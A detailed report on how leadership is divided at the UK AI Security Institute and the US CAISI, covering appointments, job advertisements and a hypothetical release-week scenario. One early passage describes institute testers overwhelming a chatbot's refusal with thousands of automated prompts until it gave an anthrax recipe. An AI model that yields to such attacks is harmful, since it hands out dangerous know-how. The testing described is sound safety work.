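# How technical chiefs and civil service directors share the leadership of the British and American AI safety institutes

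## The two institutes and the people who have led them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Their staff examine models from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, often before release, and share what they learn with the rest of government. Both were originally called AI Safety Institutes, and each has had several leaders in about three years.

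The leaders' biographies fit in places, but often don't fit, a division in which a scientist from industry runs the research and a career official runs everything else. The first two American appointments nearly reverse it. One might expect this division because the work needs people who can probe a frontier model, most of whom work in industry or universities, as well as somebody who can get money, security clearances and a minister's attention from a government.

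### What the institutes do and where they sit

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes how the government turned an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent institute, with the technology investor Ian Hogarth remaining as chair. The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry then less than a year old. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of DSIT, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the department's reasons, which concerned national security and crime.

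Much of the daily work is adversarial. A New York Times feature of May 2026, which the Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, opens with four of the UK institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The experts take such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for testing. AISI's *About* page also lists research on keeping AI systems under human control and on how they might influence people's views.

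The American body dates from the same weeks. President Biden had it set up to support his executive order on AI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The British government announced a partnership with it on 2 November 2023, three months before it had a director. The Trump administration gave it its present name in June 2025. Its scientists examine unreleased models too. According to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026), they study whether hostile actors could use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or could compromise the datasets that American developers train on.

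The British institute, AISI, is far larger than the American one. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The US institute was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to the Indian Express, or roughly a ninth of the British figure at the exchange rate used in that article. Comparing how the two divide their leadership therefore also means comparing a sizeable research organisation with a much poorer one.

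The UK institute has since moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the others. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as Prime Minister in July 2026, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The government published details of the reorganisation on 22 July in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Four months later AISI still described itself online as part of DSIT, so its web pages may not be reliable as the only evidence of who was in post and when.

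### Ministers, officials and advisers

A British minister is a politician, nearly always a member of Parliament, whom the Prime Minister appoints to run a department or part of one. The head of a large department usually has the title Secretary of State, as Kyle did. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister under Burnham, is a minister of state, one rung down, though Raconteur notes that he attends cabinet. The American equivalent of a Secretary of State in this sense is a cabinet secretary, such as Gina Raimondo, who ran the Department of Commerce under Biden. The President nominates a cabinet secretary, the Senate votes on the nomination, and the holder cannot sit in Congress. (Confusingly, Britain has a Cabinet Secretary as well, who is not a politician at all but the country's most senior civil servant.)

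Career officials are permanent government employees who work under politicians and serve whichever party is in power. In Britain their senior ranks, from lowest to highest, are deputy director, director, Director General and permanent secretary, who is a department's top official. "Director" is therefore both a civil service rank and the title of the institute's head.

Political appointees are people chosen by the government of the day, and they normally leave with it. The US government has thousands of them, at several levels of each department. The British civil service has far fewer, mostly special advisers. A minister picks these advisers personally, and their jobs end when the minister's does. They can give party-political advice, which other civil servants must not do.

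The scientists at the UK institute do not fit very well into any of these categories. They are specialists who took a government job in mid-career, and some have already gone back to research outside government.

### Who has held the posts

The table runs to the end of November 2026. "By" before a date means that the change had already happened by then. The table does not show a complete succession on the American side, where fourteen months separate the first director's departure from Chris Fall's arrival.

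| Institute | Person | Post | Dates | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ian Hogarth | Chair | Since November 2023 | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| UK | Oliver Ilott | Director | From the founding to August or September 2025 | Civil servant, Prime Minister's private office |
| UK | Adam Beaumont | Interim director | September 2025 to August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
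| UK | Henry de Zoete | Director | Since August 2026 | Start-up founder, special adviser, Prime Minister's AI adviser |
| UK | Nate Burnikell | Chief Strategy Officer | Since August 2026; a deputy director before that | Civil servant |
| UK | Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, also listed as research director | 2024 to mid-2026 | Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind |
| UK | Yarin Gal | Research director | Left by November 2026 | Oxford professor |
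| UK | Chris Summerfield | Research director | By 2025, still in post November 2026 | Head of an Oxford laboratory |
| UK | Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | By November 2026 | Google DeepMind |
| UK | Jade Leung | Chief technology officer; then vice-chair | By August 2025 to end of September 2026; vice-chair afterwards | Head of governance work at OpenAI |
| US | Elizabeth Kelly | Director | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic policy staff |
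| US | Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | From February 2024 | NIST's chief AI adviser |
| US | Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | From April 2024 | OpenAI, then a research nonprofit |
| US | Chris Fall | Director | April to July 2026 | Department of Energy under Trump's first administration |
| US | Arvind Raman | Acting director | Since summer 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University, then Department of Commerce |

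Ilott comes closest to the simple picture of a career official, but he joined the civil service only in 2017, to work on Brexit. Before that he was a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank. According to his government biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he later led on strategy for the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and then became deputy principal private secretary to the Prime Minister, in charge of the domestic affairs team in the private office. In August 2025 Ilott, the institute's founding director, was promoted to interim Director General for AI at DSIT, with the institute still among his responsibilities.

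Beaumont also came from government, but from a different part of it. Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that he had been in government roles since 2007. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, describes a senior national security leader who had also led an AI research laboratory. He is therefore an insider who has held a technical job, which does not fit the simple picture. He started in September 2025, but AISI confirmed the appointment only after Transformer asked about it. *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025) reported it on 24 October.

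De Zoete does not fit this pattern, because he is not a career official. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* describes a career that alternates between politics and business. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, founded a start-up in 2014, became a non-executive board member of the Cabinet Office in 2020, and advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024. In that last job he led the creation of the institute he now directs. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* identifies the start-up as Look After My Bills, which went through the American accelerator Y Combinator. De Zoete is also an unusual political appointee, since he advised a Conservative Prime Minister and came back two years later to run the institute under a Labour one.

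Burnikell is the career official in the current leadership. He joined the civil service through an internship scheme for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds and then the Fast Stream, its graduate programme. He worked on Covid, supply chains and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees. Despite this generalist background, he went on to do much of what one would expect a chief scientist to do. According to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that preceded the institute and later deputy director of the institute's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams.

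Irving's background is typical of the technical chiefs. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* records that he led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and co-led a theorem-proving project at Google Brain. His DeepMind work was on AI safety and alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend). Before these jobs, he worked on computational physics and geometry, some of it at the film studio Pixar. He had never worked for a government before joining AISI. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he made the move partly because he thought coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. Mudigonda has a similar background. AISI describes him as a former DeepMind research scientist from the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for new algorithms.

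Gal and Summerfield, though, are academics, and Summerfield still leads his laboratory at Oxford. Leung did come from industry, but she led the governance team at OpenAI, and her doctorate is on how states and companies ought to govern AI. Her training was the most policy-minded of the group, although her title included "technology". From August 2025 she divided her time between the institute and a second job in Downing Street, which the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She still appears to have had technical authority, since the Cabinet Office credited her with helping to build the institute's technical research capability and programme of work when she stepped back, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

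The American institute's two founding appointments nearly reversed the expected roles, since the technical chief came from inside NIST and the director from outside. Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was already NIST's chief AI adviser. Kelly, the director, came from a political job in the White House. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, of 7 February 2024, introduced her as a special assistant to the President for economic policy.

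In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, released ten weeks later on 16 April 2024, Raimondo named the industry scientist, Christiano, head of AI safety. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. She also made Adam Russell chief vision officer, Mara Campbell chief of staff and acting chief operating officer, Rob Reich a senior adviser, and Mark Latonero head of international engagement. The executive leadership now had seven members, two of whom had some claim to be the technical chief.

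The recent American directors have had short or temporary tenures. Fall resigned three months after he became director in April 2026, and the Department of Commerce gave no reason, according to Financial Express. Raman, an engineer by training, became acting director while continuing to lead the Commerce office that oversees the institute.

The simple picture of a civil service director paired with a technical chief fits one pairing well, Ilott and Irving, from 2024 until the late summer of 2025, though they also worked alongside a chief technology officer and other research directors. Of the six directors in the table, including interim and acting ones, only Ilott and Beaumont came to the job as career officials. Three had worked close to a head of government: Ilott in the Prime Minister's private office, de Zoete as a Prime Minister's adviser, and Kelly on the White House staff. Six people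 are too few to show much about how governments choose a director.

### The empty technical posts

In June 2026, AISI's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement sought a "co-leader of AISI alongside the Director" with a significant body of original research in frontier AI. Beaumont was only interim director, so candidates could not know who they would be leading the institute with. The department offering the job ceased to exist within weeks.

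No appointment had become public by late November. A copy of AISI's leadership list from 22 November 2026 has a director, a chief strategy officer, two research directors, a chair and a vice-chair, but no Chief Research Officer, chief technology officer or chief scientist. The same page has an outdated reference to DSIT, but the list is recent enough to include Leung as vice-chair, an appointment the government announced only on 23 September. The post was most likely still empty, though the institute may have chosen somebody without announcing it, as it did for a month with Beaumont.

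Irving had gone by then. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he would soon leave for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He called the institute his favourite job to date. The exact day he left is not public, but when Reed (2026) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast on 29 June 2026, he was already cofounder and chief scientist of the new organisation, Resolution. He therefore left around the middle of the year, close to when the post of Chief Research Officer was advertised. The new post may have been a higher-level replacement for his, though AISI did not present it that way.

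Gal's departure is harder to date. AISI's team page still listed him as research director on 14 November 2025, but this is poor evidence that he was still there, because the page was out of date. It also listed Ilott as director two months after Beaumont took over, and Hogarth as chair of the AI *Safety* Institute nine months after the renaming. On 23 November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page carried endorsements from Irving as "Former Chief Scientist" and Gal as "Former Research Director". Gal had therefore left by then, possibly before 14 November 2025.

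Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister in due course but named no successor for her technical role. On 12 October, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* included a call for expressions of interest from prospective research directors. Judging by their titles, Summerfield and Mudigonda, the two research directors left on the list, have probably taken over her technical duties, and Burnikell may have taken on the parts that concern strategy. No official announcement confirms this.

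*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November 2026, came from de Zoete and Burnikell, described as "AISI's Directors". De Zoete is a founder and former political adviser, and Burnikell is a civil servant who came up through the research side. Neither came to the institute from a career as an AI scientist.

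## How British official documents divide the work

The institute had planned for a different pair of leaders from the two who signed the November letter. In June 2026 it advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer (CRO) at the same time. These advertisements probably contain the most detailed account the British government has published of how the leadership is divided. The job description in the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* ends by describing the two post-holders as "equal co-leaders", jointly responsible for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation, who would together lead about 200 staff. The CRO would lead on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact, while the Director would lead on policy, national security and operations.

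A job description shows what an employer intended when hiring, but it is much weaker evidence of what people then do. The CRO post apparently stayed empty, and AISI did not mention a Chief Strategy Officer, Burnikell's present post, in either of the June descriptions. AISI also had to attract applicants, which gave it a reason to make each job sound as big as possible. Some of the overlap between the two posts may come from that rather than from a plan for two people to do the same work. AISI attached a longer information pack to each advertisement, where it may have separated the two roles more carefully.

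### How equal the co-leaders would have been

The word "equal" appears only in the Director's job description. In the CRO's job description, AISI called the CRO a "co-leader". In the opening lines, the Director "will lead AISI at a pivotal moment", while the CRO "will help lead" it. Much of the surrounding text is identical, so the different verb may be either deliberate or an oversight.

The essential criteria also slightly favour the Director. Applicants for that post needed a record of "holding overall accountability for outcomes and quality" in a complex organisation and the ability to align technical, policy and operational work. The CRO would also be "personally accountable", but only for how the institute produces scientific and technical impact. Pay favoured the CRO, whose salary was far higher. An applicant who read only the CRO's advertisement could reasonably have expected to run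 the science under a Director, while someone who read both would have expected a partnership.

Even if the two were equals, both were probably meant to report to Ilott, by then DSIT's Director General for Emerging Technology and AI, although neither advertisement names a manager. Both advertisements directed candidates to him for an information session, and to his office for informal conversations with the "vacancy holder". Responsibility for money lay above him in the department. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the institute's predecessor, wrote in its first progress report that DSIT's permanent secretary was its Accounting Officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for a department's spending.

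Two equal leaders need someone above them to settle their disagreements, but AISI included no rule for this in either advertisement. It also did not mention the chair, although Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State in 2023 and might have been a natural arbiter. A Director General who managed both co-leaders could have settled a dispute, but the institute moved to the Cabinet Office within weeks, and the person above them may have changed as a result.

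### The duties compared

In the table below, "sole" means AISI gave the duty to one post only, and "shared" means it gave the duty to the two people together. "Claimed by both" means each description lists the duty as that person's own, with little or nothing about how the two would divide it.

| Duty | Director | Chief Research Officer | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Shares responsibility for the institute's overall strategy | Owns the technical vision and decides the technical focus areas | Sole (CRO) |
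| Advice to ministers | Advises ministers and senior officials, working with the CRO | Advises ministers and senior officials | Claimed by both |
| Relations with AI companies | Secures the companies' cooperation while keeping the institute independent | Represents the government directly with the companies | Claimed by both |
| International work | Oversees international strategy, sets British objectives and represents the UK | Represents the government with international partners | Claimed by both |
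| National security community | Leads the relationship and handles highly sensitive issues | Gives technical and scientific advice | Claimed by both, with the Director in the lead |
| Public representation | No specific duty | Represents the institute publicly at the highest levels | Sole (CRO) |
| Staff | Co-leads all staff; builds a culture that attracts and keeps talented people | Co-leads all staff; attracts researchers and engineers | Shared |
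| Security and assurance | Ensures sound security, ethics, assurance and risk management | No specific duty | Sole (Director) |

The CRO has the stronger claim to research priorities, with authority to make "high stakes decisions about technical focus areas", while the Director has no comparable power. But the Director is jointly responsible for strategy, and a research organisation's strategy consists largely of what it chooses to research. If ministers wanted more work on fraud and the CRO wanted more on loss of control, the Director could argue that the choice was strategic as well as technical. The CRO could equally claim a say in decisions beyond research, because AISI wanted that person to "determine where AISI can have the greatest influence", which concerns the whole institute.

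The two job descriptions are nearly identical on advice to ministers. Each person would give "clear, timely and authoritative advice" on what developments in frontier AI mean for security, resilience and public policy. The Director would also work with the CRO to make sure that the advice rested on sound technical understanding, but the CRO had no matching duty to consult the Director. Briefing a minister alone on a technical question would therefore neglect part of the Director's job description but not the CRO's.

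The descriptions of the two roles only partly match a division of the work with companies that might be sensible, in which the Director would negotiate access to models and the CRO would discuss the results with the companies' scientists. The Director's description fits fairly well, because it concerns cooperation, independence and public trust. But the CRO's includes representing the UK government "directly" with AI companies, which goes well beyond a scientific conversation.

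The same problem arises in international work. Only the Director would decide what Britain wants from international cooperation on AI safety and security, but both the Director and the CRO would then represent the country. The CRO's "international partners" presumably include other governments' testing bodies, such as CAISI, so an American official would have had two contacts in London who could each speak for the British government.

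The division is clearer in dealings with the national security community, meaning the intelligence agencies and the officials who work with them. The Director leads that relationship, including when decisions are urgent, and the CRO advises. Someone at GCHQ would probably ask the CRO how dangerous a model was and go to the Director to agree on a response.

AISI chose the CRO to represent it publicly, which is a little surprising because the head of a government body is usually its public face. The Director's only part in this is joint responsibility for the institute's reputation. Perhaps AISI thought researchers and companies would listen more readily to a scientist with a reputation of their own.

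The Director alone is responsible for security and assurance, and this could give the Director considerable influence over the research. Some of the institute's experiments involve unreleased models or information about biological weapons. A Director who thought the security or ethical arrangements for one of them were inadequate would have grounds to delay it, even though the CRO had chosen the topic. AISI did not describe such a veto, but it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible for risk management without something like one.

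Managing staff is the only duty in the table that the two clearly share, and the documents do not explain how this works in practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*, an advertisement from early 2026, the Research Unit had around 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers. If the CRO managed that unit and the Director managed everybody else, the CRO would have had more than half of the 200 people. But AISI did not say that the co-leaders would divide the staff this way, and it may have wanted them to manage the senior team jointly.

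### A dangerous result four days before a release

These overlaps could cause trouble. Suppose a developer has given AISI early access to a model it plans to release on Friday. On Monday evening the institute's cyber team gets past the model's safeguards and discovers, before anyone at the company knows, that the model can take over the kind of computer that controls a water treatment works without human help.

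The release decision stays with the company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers presented to Parliament, said that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Companies also give the institute early access voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted in October 2026. Before Friday, AISI can therefore gather more evidence and try to persuade people with it, but it cannot stop the release.

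Somebody has to decide on Monday night what to test next. The team could repeat the attack to make sure it was not a fluke, try it on other control systems, or check whether a small change to the safeguards would block it. There is probably not time for all of these. The CRO has the best claim to make this choice, as the person who leads on scientific direction, though in practice a team leader or research director might make it before the CRO had heard the news. ("Technical focus areas" sounds more like a plan for the coming months than a decision about Tuesday morning.)

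The CRO's authority is limited, however. A realistic test may need details of how British water companies protect their systems, which may be secret. The founding paper says that only governments can run tests on national security matters because they have access to "very sensitive knowledge". The Director leads the relationship with the agencies that hold such knowledge, and is also responsible for the security arrangements that determine who in the institute may see it. If the agencies would rather have an answer about power stations, the Director has to tell the CRO. I expect most pairs of leaders would agree on this within an hour. If they did not, the job descriptions favour the CRO on the scientific question and the Director on the agencies' cooperation, both of which the test needs.

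The minister needs to know by Tuesday, and both co-leaders have a duty to report it. They would most likely brief the minister together, since the Director must already work with the CRO on technical advice. But suppose the Director wants to warn the minister at once, while the CRO thinks a single successful attack is weak evidence and wants another day of tests. Neither description gives the CRO a right to delay the briefing or the Director a right to proceed without the CRO's agreement. The CRO could also give the minister a separate, more cautious account, and the minister would then have two authoritative opinions from one institute.

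The call to the company is the most awkward step, because it could include a technical report, a request to delay the release, or both. The CRO is the obvious person to explain the attack to the company's safety researchers. But a request for delay could damage a voluntary relationship on which the institute depends, and securing the company's cooperation is part of the Director's job. The CRO also represents the government directly to the company, so if the CRO told its researchers that the problem needed two more weeks of work, the company could easily take this as an official request for delay, even if the Director had decided not to make one.

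An American developer would complicate things further. The Indian Express mentioned reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, so AISI might want to speak to Washington before pressing an American company. That call falls more naturally to the Director, who sets the objectives for international cooperation, but again both people represent the UK. Neither description specifies who would decide to ask for a delay in the first place. With so much at stake, the co-leaders would probably take that decision to the minister, and the order of their calls would then matter a good deal.

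### Earlier descriptions of the roles

The UK government began with one leader. Its announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June 2023, said Hogarth would chair the new taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised the chair and his team enough delegated authority to make decisions quickly. The announcement mentions no separate director or chief scientist.

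Less than three months later, the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report of September 2023 distinguished between officials and scientists. In it, Hogarth announced Ilott as Director and Gal as Research Director, with Gal keeping his Oxford post. He wrote that Ilott's leadership of "the talented civil service team" would be critical, and that building this team had been as important as building the technical one. He did not say whether Gal would report to Ilott.

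Hogarth also praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves, the US Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, was the superior of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos. Taken literally, the comparison would put the Director above the scientists. Hogarth probably meant Groves's drive, not his position, but the comparison is still odd for one of two equals.

The founding paper of November 2023 described a more conventional structure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that Hogarth would continue as chair and that it would soon begin the process of appointing a Chief Executive. The Chief Executive would have run the whole organisation, with no technical chief of equal rank. The title did not last, and Ilott led the institute as Director.

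Technical leadership was spread across several people. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced in February that Irving and Summerfield would join Gal as research directors. Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts, but Hogarth named no specific area for Irving. Rumman Chowdhury had also received the title in October 2023, but by February she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together. The institute then had 23 technical researchers, or about eight for each of the three research directors.

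Leung became chief technology officer in the spring. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, Hogarth described the three research directors and Leung as the "research leadership team". He did not explain how a chief technology officer's work would differ from a research director's, or how any of the four would work with Ilott.

By August 2025 the technical side had a clearer hierarchy. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) advertised for someone to run one of three teams (Safeguards, Cyber and Autonomous Systems, or Control) or to propose a new one. The director would work with Irving, by then chief scientist, and Leung to shape strategy across the organisation, and would "help decide which research questions matter most". The director would also deal with AI companies, national security partners and allied governments, so the overlaps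 of June 2026 already existed at this lower level.

That advertisement does not mention the Director, perhaps because there was none to name. AISI posted it on 27 August, around the time Ilott was moving to his new job and before Beaumont had started. The omission therefore may not mean that the scientists set the strategy without the Director.

The early 2026 advertisement for a deputy director of the Research Unit suggests that technical specialists are not the only people who lead the research. The AI Security Institute wanted somebody to co-lead the unit with another deputy director and take direct responsibility for half its teams, including those on chemical and biological risks and on human influence. This person would "set direction" with the research directors and work closely with ministers and the heads of AI companies, but did not need to be a hands-on technical specialist. The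 role seems to match Burnikell's work as a deputy director.

Another advertisement from the spring, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, comes closest to formal co-leadership before June. It still used the institute's old name, AI Safety Institute, and gave the reporting line as "AISI Director / CTO". This could mean that the deputy would have two managers, or that AISI had not decided between them. The job covered recruitment, personnel, finance, buildings, computing and security, so the technical chief had at least a possible role in supervising the administration. The June plan would have reduced that role, because it put operations under the Director.

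The institute's hiring arrangements also paired the two leaders. Beaumont chaired the selection panels for both deputy director posts, and candidates for the research post had their final interviews with the Director and the chief technology officer. (The spring advertisement also gives the institute around 250 staff, against approximately 200 in June. AISI did not explain the difference, which may come from how it counted people.)

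The pairing was therefore older than June 2026, but the government did not call a technical chief the Director's equal or assign each of them a list of fields in any of these earlier documents. The CRO post would also have given one scientist much of the authority previously divided among a chief scientist, a chief technology officer, several research directors and two deputy directors.

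## How American official documents divide the work

In 2024 the American institute had one head, its director Elizabeth Kelly, who was responsible for all of it. None of the other six people whom Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named to the leadership had anything close to the equal standing that AISI later planned for its Chief Research Officer.

There is less evidence for America than for Britain. Most of it comes from Raimondo's press releases of February and April 2024, which contain a sentence or two on each person's duties and much more on their careers. Britain's AISI was writing for applicants, who needed to know what the job involved, while Raimondo was introducing people she had already chosen, so she had less reason to be precise.

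### Seven people and their duties

The table paraphrases the duties that NIST published in February 2024 and NIST added to in April.

| Post | Holder | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | Leads, manages and oversees the institute; coordinates with other AI work in NIST, the Commerce Department and the rest of government |
| Chief technology officer | Elham Tabassi | Leads key technical programmes; shapes research, guidance and model evaluations |
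| Head of AI safety | Paul Christiano | Designs and conducts tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security; contributes to guidance on testing and on reducing risks |
| Chief vision officer | Adam Russell | Shapes the vision and strategy, helps to carry them out, and explains the vision to outsiders |
| Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Mara Campbell | Coordinates staff and decision-making; designs, runs and oversees operations |
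| Head of international engagement | Mark Latonero | Leads work with other countries' institutes and international bodies |
| Senior adviser | Rob Reich | Advises the institute; leads its contacts with civil society |

Tabassi's and Christiano's duties overlapped in the testing of models. Tabassi's included shaping efforts to evaluate "advanced large language models", and the frontier models that Christiano was to test were mostly large language models. Perhaps Christiano was meant to run the national security tests himself while Tabassi supervised a wider programme that also covered research and standards. Christiano was only to "contribute guidance", which suggests that somebody else, most likely Tabassi, was in charge of the wider programme. But neither release gives a reporting line for him, so he may have worked for Tabassi or directly for Kelly.

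The two also had different kinds of authority. Tabassi had been associate director for emerging technologies in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and had led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. She knew the NIST scientists the small new institute would depend on. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and had started a leading project, now part of the nonprofit METR, to test frontier models from outside the companies. He was much closer than Tabassi to frontier developers' work.

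The press releases make it fairly clear that Kelly could settle a dispute between Christiano and Tabassi over staff time, because she managed the institute. They don't show which of the two would otherwise prevail if Christiano wanted the institute's few engineers to spend a month testing whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and Tabassi wanted the same engineers to finish guidance that was due.

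Kelly had less administrative work than the British Director would have had. Campbell, who ran operations, is the closest match in this group to the official who looks after everything except the science. She had been deputy chief operating officer of the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, where she managed internal operations for 300 staff. Latonero, who came from the White House science office, handled the international work, which the British plan gave to both co-leaders.

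Russell's job is the hardest to classify. He directed the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California, and before that managed research programmes for American defence and intelligence agencies. He could have had much influence over Tabassi's and Christiano's work through the strategy, or he could have been mainly a spokesman. The institute published its *Strategic Vision* on 21 May 2024, only five weeks after Raimondo announced his appointment, which left him little time to shape it.

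All seven worked under Laurie Locascio, the Director of NIST and Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who in turn worked under Raimondo. Raimondo named the seven, including the head of AI safety, while Locascio only welcomes them in the releases. Locascio may have had a large part in choosing them, and politicians normally make such announcements. Still, a cabinet secretary put her name to the choice of a technical chief, whereas in Britain the institute's Director, an official, chaired the selection panels even for deputy directors.

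### Kelly's account of her job

On 31 July 2024, Kelly gave an interview to Gregory Allen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (CSIS, 2024), she divides the institute's work into testing, guidance and research. Testing meant building evaluations and running them on new models before release, which she expected to start within months. Guidance meant advising developers on matters such as preventing misuse and labelling AI-generated content. Research was meant to inform both, and she thought it unusual for one government body to do all three.

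When Allen asked why the institute had chosen to do fundamental research, Kelly pointed to NIST's long scientific history rather than presenting the priority as her own, and said this history was why the institute belonged there. Much of the guidance came from President Biden's executive order, which set deadlines. The institute and NIST had published several documents the previous Friday, 270 days after the order, and Kelly was proud that the government had not missed a deadline. The order limited her freedom over guidance, whoever her scientists were. She probably had more freedom over testing, because the companies had agreed to it voluntarily and the methods were new.

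Kelly described her own role as organisational. She had helped to build and sell a start-up and had later worked on the executive order at the White House, and she said the job combined the two, since she had to create something that could move quickly and make it work inside a government. But she also answered technical questions. The executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Allen asked about this threshold. Kelly replied that the institute would look at what a model could do as well as its size, since some smaller models were now doing better on tests of scientific knowledge. Kelly, a lawyer by training, was publicly explaining a technical judgement about which models to examine. She nearly always said "we" in the interview, so it is impossible to tell whether she had reached this judgement herself or taken it from Christiano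 or Tabassi.

The same exchange showed a limit to her authority. The companies would send their reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department, because it had the legal power to demand them. Allen had assumed Kelly would be in charge of this. She said the two bodies worked closely together, but only someone higher in the department could have given orders to both.

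Kelly called Raimondo "my boss" and Christiano "my head of safety". These phrases are weak evidence of the chain of command, because Raimondo was the boss of everybody in the department and most managers say "my" about anyone in their organisation. They also leave out Locascio, who was above Kelly, and Tabassi, who was below her. Kelly did not mention Tabassi or Russell, although she praised the risk management framework that Tabassi had led.

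Kelly brought up Christiano twice, without naming him, as an inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they would rate highly. The second time, Allen had just recalled wondering who in the US government was qualified to test the companies' models. Christiano's reputation was part of Kelly's answer to people who doubted the institute, so she had a reason to talk about him whatever his rank. It may also have given him some influence that would not appear in any press release.

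### Who has led the institute since February 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office. Craig Burkhardt held the post above hers, director of NIST, only in an acting capacity. According to Axios (2025), he could fill in only until about August, and Trump had not nominated anybody for the permanent job, which needs the Senate's approval.

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced the change to CAISI in June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The remit changed along with the name, but the chain of command stayed the same on paper. Slides by NIST (2025) from that month confirm that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST. They also list acting heads for at least six other NIST functions, including finance and legal affairs, so CAISI was not the only part of the agency without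 settled leadership.

It is unclear who ran CAISI between Kelly's departure and April 2026. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, published in July 2026, counts three testing chiefs lost in about a year. Two are Collin Burns and Chris Fall. The third could be Kelly, though she had left seventeen months earlier, or someone who led the institute in between.

Burns's was the one appointment the administration reversed. He became director in April 2026 and was out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The company was on very bad terms with the administration by then. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted it for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

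A career at a frontier company was Christiano's main qualification in 2024 but apparently disqualified Burns two years later. Within a week, the White House also reversed the choice of a director two levels below the cabinet. This suggests that officials in the formal chain through NIST and Commerce did not make the final decision on who led CAISI, although the account rests on press reports and the administration may have had other reasons for the reversal.

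Fall, who had much more experience of government, replaced Burns within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, where he was acting chief scientist, and at the Department of Energy, where he directed the Office of Science during Trump's first term. He then spent about three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and was advising the deputy secretary of commerce when CAISI needed a director. The Commerce Department praised his "scientific leadership" when it confirmed to MeriTalk that he had been appointed. He was a manager of science who knew how departments work, so he combined some of what the British plan would have divided between two people. As far as his published career shows, he had not worked at a company that builds frontier models.

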